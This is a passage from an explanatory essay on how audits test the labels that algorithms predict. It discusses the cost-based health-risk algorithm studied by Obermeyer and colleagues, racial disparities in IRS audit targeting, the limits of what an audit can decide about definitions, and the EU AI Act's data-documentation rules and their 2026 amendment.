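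Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to data, including the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred them to their doctors for consideration if it was above the 55th.

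The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

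The gap appeared only when the researchers compared patients with similar health. On average, care for Black patients cost more ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they were sicker.

The audit first simulated a correction to the hospital's list. It replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

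They then trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
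| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last, to 26.7%, yet a developer who looked only at predictive performance might have considered the models nearly interchangeable. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve than the 46.5% from the simulated correction, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

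Doctors' judgment did not make up for the flaw in the label. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the programme had enrolled patients at random within each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

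This is strong evidence that cost was a poor label for the algorithm's stated aim, but it does not show that the number of chronic conditions is the right one. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before anyone can count it, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than the count suggests. Health systems also assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help, and neither label measures that benefit.

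Cost also remains a legitimate target for a programme meant to reduce spending, and some health systems still use it. Each month, a trial at UCLA, listed in MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, offers its care programme to a random half of the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. The other half normally wait ten months. The trial can show whether the programme helps patients with high predicted costs, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs would have benefited more.

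### Two targets for a tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must choose which tax returns to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, they got access to the data through the Treasury Department after the president ordered federal agencies to assess racial equity.

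The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's names and neighbourhood. They then calculated the racial gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it, and checked their assumptions using people whose race was known from other records. Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited, a range that accounts for uncertainty about race but not for errors in the labels.

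Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low incomes. Taxpayers can underpay by hiding income or by claiming a credit they don't qualify for. According to public documents, the main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looked for overclaimed credits. The researchers asked who would be audited if the IRS looked for all underpaid tax instead.

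To answer this, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits from a random sample of returns that the IRS checks almost line by line. Ordinary audits were unsuitable because they cover only returns that someone chose to check. The researchers used the EITC claimants in the sample to simulate audit selection under each target, at audit rates from 0.1% to 3%. They ranked claimants by a model's predictions in one version and by what the random audits had actually found in another. The table gives the results at 1.45%, the share of EITC claimants whom the IRS audited.

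| How claimants are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

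Changing the target reverses the racial gap. Few of the people who underpaid most were Black. These people had usually hidden large amounts of business income, which made them appear poor enough for the credit. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and these mistakes lead to large overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is one reason, because an unmarried partner who helps support a child often cannot claim that child.

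The rankings by actual results also separate the effect of the target from that of prediction errors. Even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points. With predicted overclaims it is 1.75 points, close to the real gap of 1.96. The target therefore explains part of the disparity, and prediction errors probably add to it. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

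Targeting all underpaid tax instead would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns, so the change would make the audits almost ten times as expensive. The extra underpayments found would far exceed the extra cost, but with its current staff the IRS might have to audit fewer people.

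The details of the IRS's system are confidential, so the simulations do not test it directly. But the model trained on credit overclaims is probably a good substitute, because it used similar data to the IRS's system and produced a similar racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, also cite independent research from 2024 that found a racial gap in audit rates among residents of tax-subsidised apartments.

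Neither target measures fraud, because an underpayment can be accidental or a tax preparer's fault. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that many wrong claims are honest mistakes about complicated rules. In ordinary audits by post, the IRS also generally rejects a claim if the taxpayer does not reply, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. A model trained on those results would partly learn to predict who replies.

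### Why an audit cannot choose the definition

These studies show how much an audit can find out with good access. The argument that it still cannot settle a contested definition has four premises:

1. An audit checks a label by comparing it with something else, such as a written definition, another measure or the results of a different label.
2. If auditors compare the label with a definition, someone has already chosen that definition.
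3. If they compare two definitions, they learn what follows from each, such as who gets selected and how much it costs.
4. Nobody can infer from those consequences which definition is right without deciding what the label is for and which consequences matter most.

An audit can find some labeling problems whatever the label's definition, such as an annotator giving the same file a 1 on Monday and a 0 on Friday. Fixing these would make the labels consistent, but it would not show that they measure the intended category.

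The second premise does not make the comparison arbitrary, because auditors can use the agency's own definition. If an agency says it is looking for deceit, auditors can fairly check whether the cases it labels involve deceit. If many do not, they can conclude that the label departs from the agency's stated meaning, which is often the most useful finding an audit can make.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because facts do change people's minds about definitions. The manufacturer of the health algorithm began testing a new label after seeing the audit's results. But it had been using medical cost as a convenient stand-in for health needs, not as a definition of them, and the audit showed that cost was a bad stand-in. Many disputes that seem to be about definitions are like this, so audits can resolve more of them than the argument might imply.

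People can agree on the facts and still disagree about which target to choose. Two tax officials could accept every number in Elzayn and colleagues' table, but one may think that credits need special protection from wrong claims, while the other wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible.

Sometimes the law has already set the definition an agency must use. Under the American food-assistance rules, fraud requires a deliberate act. If a state used a column of overpayments to decide whom to punish for fraud, auditors could say that the label was wrong for that purpose, whatever they thought fraud should mean. A hospital's official criteria can likewise set the definition for a tool that sorts referrals.

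Agencies can be mistaken about what the law requires. According to CSSP, an American policy organisation, the IRS has scrutinised tax credits more closely partly because it wrongly believed that a law on improper payments required it to. Elzayn and colleagues also say that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underpayments. The law may also leave the key word undefined, as Dutch law does with "abuse" of student grants.

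Even a clear law settles only which definition officials must use. Critics can accept that a column follows the law and still argue that the law should treat careless people differently. A legal definition is still valuable to an auditor as a standard that neither the auditor nor the agency invented.

### What European law will require

A law can also leave the definition to developers but make them write it down. The European Union's AI Act (2024) does this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act would probably cover a welfare-screening model like Amsterdam's.

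Article 10 of the Act sets rules for the data used to train and test these systems. Developers must have suitable procedures for collecting and labelling data, and must state their assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Under Annex IV, their technical documents must describe where the training data came from, how the developers selected them and how they were labelled.

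Together, these duties should produce a written account of the labelling rule and its intended meaning, but they do not guarantee that the label is valid. If a developer writes, "We assume that an unreported change indicates fraud," others can easily find and challenge the assumption, which may still be false. Article 10 also requires data to be relevant to the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. A regulator could use this requirement against a plainly unsuitable label, but would still need a definition of fraud to identify errors in fraud labels.

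The documents are for regulators. The Act does not require developers to publish them, so journalists in the position of Lighthouse Reports would still have to ask for them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the original Act, makes one kind of audit easier. The Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but it gives outside auditors no right to the data. With this permission, an agency could check, without guessing ethnicity from people's names as the American researchers had to do with race, whether its labels treat ethnic groups differently.

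The amendment also delays the duties themselves. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* adds that the amendment simplifies smaller companies' documentation duties.

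Until December 2027, then, these provisions will not oblige a city with a welfare-screening model to record what its label is supposed to measure.
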